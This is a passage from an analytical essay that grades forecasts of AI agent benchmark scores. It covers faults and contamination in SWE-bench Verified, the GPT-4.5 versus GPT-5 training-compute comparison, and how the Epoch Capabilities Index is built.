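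All four graded forecasts were more accurate than assuming that scores would not change. Repeating Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores would have been off by about 44 points on SWE-bench with low elicitation and 19 with high elicitation. When the forecasts were made, the highest scores were 35% on Cybench and about 0.6 on RE-Bench. But this baseline was easy to beat because scores rose so quickly that year.

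The low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench is the clearest failure. In log-odds, scores rose from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 33% by more than twice the predicted amount. Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't fully fit the definition of low elicitation, because it ran with a high reasoning setting, which uses the kind of extra inference compute that the forecast excluded. But the miss doesn't depend on one exceptional model, since Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that came tenth in the comparison, scored 70.0%.

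Pimpale and colleagues expected better scaffolds to add 33 points in January 2026, but the actual difference was about 4. Developers had probably trained models to do much of what elaborate scaffolds used to do for them. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, the choice of scaffold changed the score by 25% for GPT-5 but 4% for GPT-5.4, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. A curve fitted to older models in a simple scaffold could not have predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less.

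The Cybench miss is less certain because the benchmark has only 40 tasks. At a score of 66%, sampling noise alone gives a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the 16-point miss is just over two standard errors.

The published RE-Bench score is for Gemini 3 Pro and leaves out two of the seven tasks. If the model had scored zero on both, its average over all seven would still have been 0.81, above the forecast. The amount of elicitation behind the published score is less clear. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* gives an earlier RE-Bench result for o4-mini with a total time budget of 32 hours, which is more than minimal effort. If Gemini 3 Pro had a similar budget, part of the forecast's error comes from comparing a low-elicitation forecast with a run that had more resources.

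These figures alone aren't enough to trace the errors to one of the method's two steps. The Elo ratings may have risen faster than the straight line, or agents may have improved more than their ratings did. Putting the new models' actual ratings into the S-curve, as Bhagia and colleagues did with task loss, would separate these two explanations. Even then, ratings depend on which other models are in the pool, so a rating from 2026 isn't quite comparable to one from early 2025.

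Human forecasters did about as well on two of the benchmarks and better on the third. In an AI Digest survey of 421 people, the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were 88% on SWE-bench Verified, 62% on Cybench and 1.1 on RE-Bench, although the RE-Bench forecast was for the best score at any level of elicitation.

### How a faulty benchmark spoils the grade

The survey, the fitted curve and AI 2027, a widely read scenario, all overestimated the best SWE-bench score. AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. The benchmark itself may be part of the reason, since such different methods missed in the same direction.

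OpenAI, which had helped to create SWE-bench Verified, published an audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It examined 138 of the 500 problems, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded one particular implementation. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct solution with a different name fails.
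- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If they were all unsolvable, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and no model could have reached the high-elicitation forecast of 87%. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed a ceiling of 100%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes, and OpenAI concluded that all three had been trained on some of this material.

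The two faults push the score in opposite directions. Suppose a model can fix 90% of the 418 problems without a known fault. It scores 75.2% if it fails all 82 faulty ones, and 81.4% if it passes 31 of them from memory. This difference of about 6 points is as large as the high-elicitation forecast's error, so we can't tell from the published score whether that forecast was too high. Even after subtracting 6 points for remembered solutions, the actual score would be 17 points above the low-elicitation forecast. Training on the benchmark could also have raised scores on the problems without a known fault, by an amount nobody has measured.

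The number of unsolvable problems is disputed. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, noted that 87% of the problems it had tested had been solved by at least one model, and doubted that faults explained why scores stood near 80%. Later results partly support that view. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 87.6% in April 2026, according to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, about three months after the January date forecast for that level. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) shows that by September, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.0% in the same kind of minimal scaffold as the "bash only" comparison. If the tests were unchanged, a model that failed only 15 of the 500 problems must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI judged faulty. It may have remembered the solutions or guessed what the tests required, or the auditors may have been too strict. A forecaster can't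 attribute the last few percentage points to better programming without knowing which explanation is correct.

Evaluators have also used different subsets of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, Anthropic tested an earlier Claude model on 489, and Epoch AI itself uses 484. A model that scores 80% on 477 tasks would score 76.3% on all 500 if it failed the other 23. This 3.7-point difference alone could account for more than half of a 6-point forecast error.

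Forecasters who move to a newer benchmark again have little data. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then re-examined that benchmark as well. By the time a forecaster had enough scores to fit a curve, most of the rise would have been over.

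### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

A date trend can also succeed when a compute trend fails, as in the best-known case, OpenAI's 2025 models. Each whole-numbered GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining to continue that pattern. Epoch AI instead judged it very likely that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. Yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search, so ranking the two models by pretraining compute gives the wrong order.

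OpenAI has not published either figure, so this case relies on Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI concentrated on post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Developers then found ways to train "reasoning models", which write out long intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods can give the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, though it calls this a rough figure that depends on the benchmark.

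In its dollar example, a developer who spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on older post-training could get similar performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on newer post-training. Post-training adds so little to the totals, $202 million and $22 million, that a forecaster who counted all training compute rather than pretraining alone would still have wrongly ranked the first model higher.

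This does not refute scaling laws for pretraining, which describe what happens when a developer adds compute and keeps the recipe. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4 is a better test of those laws, since GPT-4.5 used about ten times the pretraining compute without the newer reasoning training. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, which Meta had released over eight months. GPT-4.5 scored about as well as, or better than, that trend predicted from GPT-4's results and the extra compute. The test assumes that OpenAI's models gain from compute at the same rate as Meta's, and that nothing else important changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. If so, the result is modest evidence that the pretraining trend still held in the same year that ranking models by pretraining compute put GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in the wrong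 order.

The comparison is more informative about reinforcement learning, which a scaling law for such models has to include as a separate input. Shen and colleagues' chess law does this, but nobody can fit one to GPT-5 without knowing how much compute went into pretraining and how much into reinforcement learning. A fixed correction for post-training would soon be out of date. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale up reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would equal it after eight months. Epoch AI expects that such growth can't continue for much more than a year, and that OpenAI will then return to larger training runs.

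Models also differ in inference compute, which no measure of training can capture. A reasoning model may use many times as much compute per answer, so GPT-5's lead reflects both its training and the extra compute it uses on each question. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to score both models under the same limit on inference compute, and then raise the limit. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) attribute a growing share of recent progress to post-training and inference compute together, but note that more compute for initial training also continues to improve models.

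Including research compute probably changes the order again, with GPT-5 taking more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. But that spending supports many experiments and several models at once, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much went to each model.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

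A general capability score avoids the question of which compute to count. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results on 59 benchmarks into a single number for each of 264 models, according to Epoch AI. The models did not all take the same tests, so a plain average would favour those tested on easy ones. The statistical approach, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. For model $m$ and benchmark $b$,

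$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(c_m - d_b)}},$$

where $c_m$ is the model's capability, $d_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ its steepness.

An invented example with a steepness of 1 shows how this links tests. Model X scores 80% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, so the hard benchmark is 2.8 units more difficult. Model Y has been tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty and is 1.4 units above X's. The formula predicts that Y would score 94% on the easy benchmark. Harder benchmarks can extend the scale in this way after the old ones have reached their ceilings, as long as some models have been tested on both.

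Before fitting, Epoch AI corrects the scores for guessing. If a benchmark has a known error rate, it also rescales them so that the best possible score counts as 100%. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers contained errors, so a score of 40% on those tiers would count as about 70%. This correction works only if models fail the faulty problems. If it were applied to SWE-bench Verified using the 82 problems OpenAI found faulty, Claude Opus 5's score of 97.0% would become 116%.

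A forecaster can check whether a new model is on trend by fitting a line through the index values of past record-holders against their release dates, extending it to the new model's date and comparing the model's index value with the line. Because it uses the index, this check depends less on any one benchmark than the agent forecasts did. But the line relates scores only to dates, so a model landing on it doesn't confirm either of the two explanations in the earlier table. A model above the line might have used more compute, a better recipe or more inference.

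Epoch AI's method for building the index makes these harder to separate. For each benchmark, Epoch AI takes a model's highest score across all settings, including how long the model may reason, so two models with the same index value may have used very different amounts of inference compute. Fourteen of the 59 benchmarks, including Cybench and MMLU, rely on scores reported by developers, who may get higher scores from their own models than an outside tester would.

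A forecaster also has to fix the version of the index in advance. Adding a benchmark or a model changes the joint fit and can shift the values of older models, so a prediction made on one version is not strictly comparable with a result from the next. Epoch AI drops models with fewer than four scores, so a newly released model can lack a value until enough results appear. The first results are often the ones its developer chose to publish, so an early value may be too high. The safest approach is to keep the old models and benchmarks fixed and wait until independent testers have scored the new model on those benchmarks.
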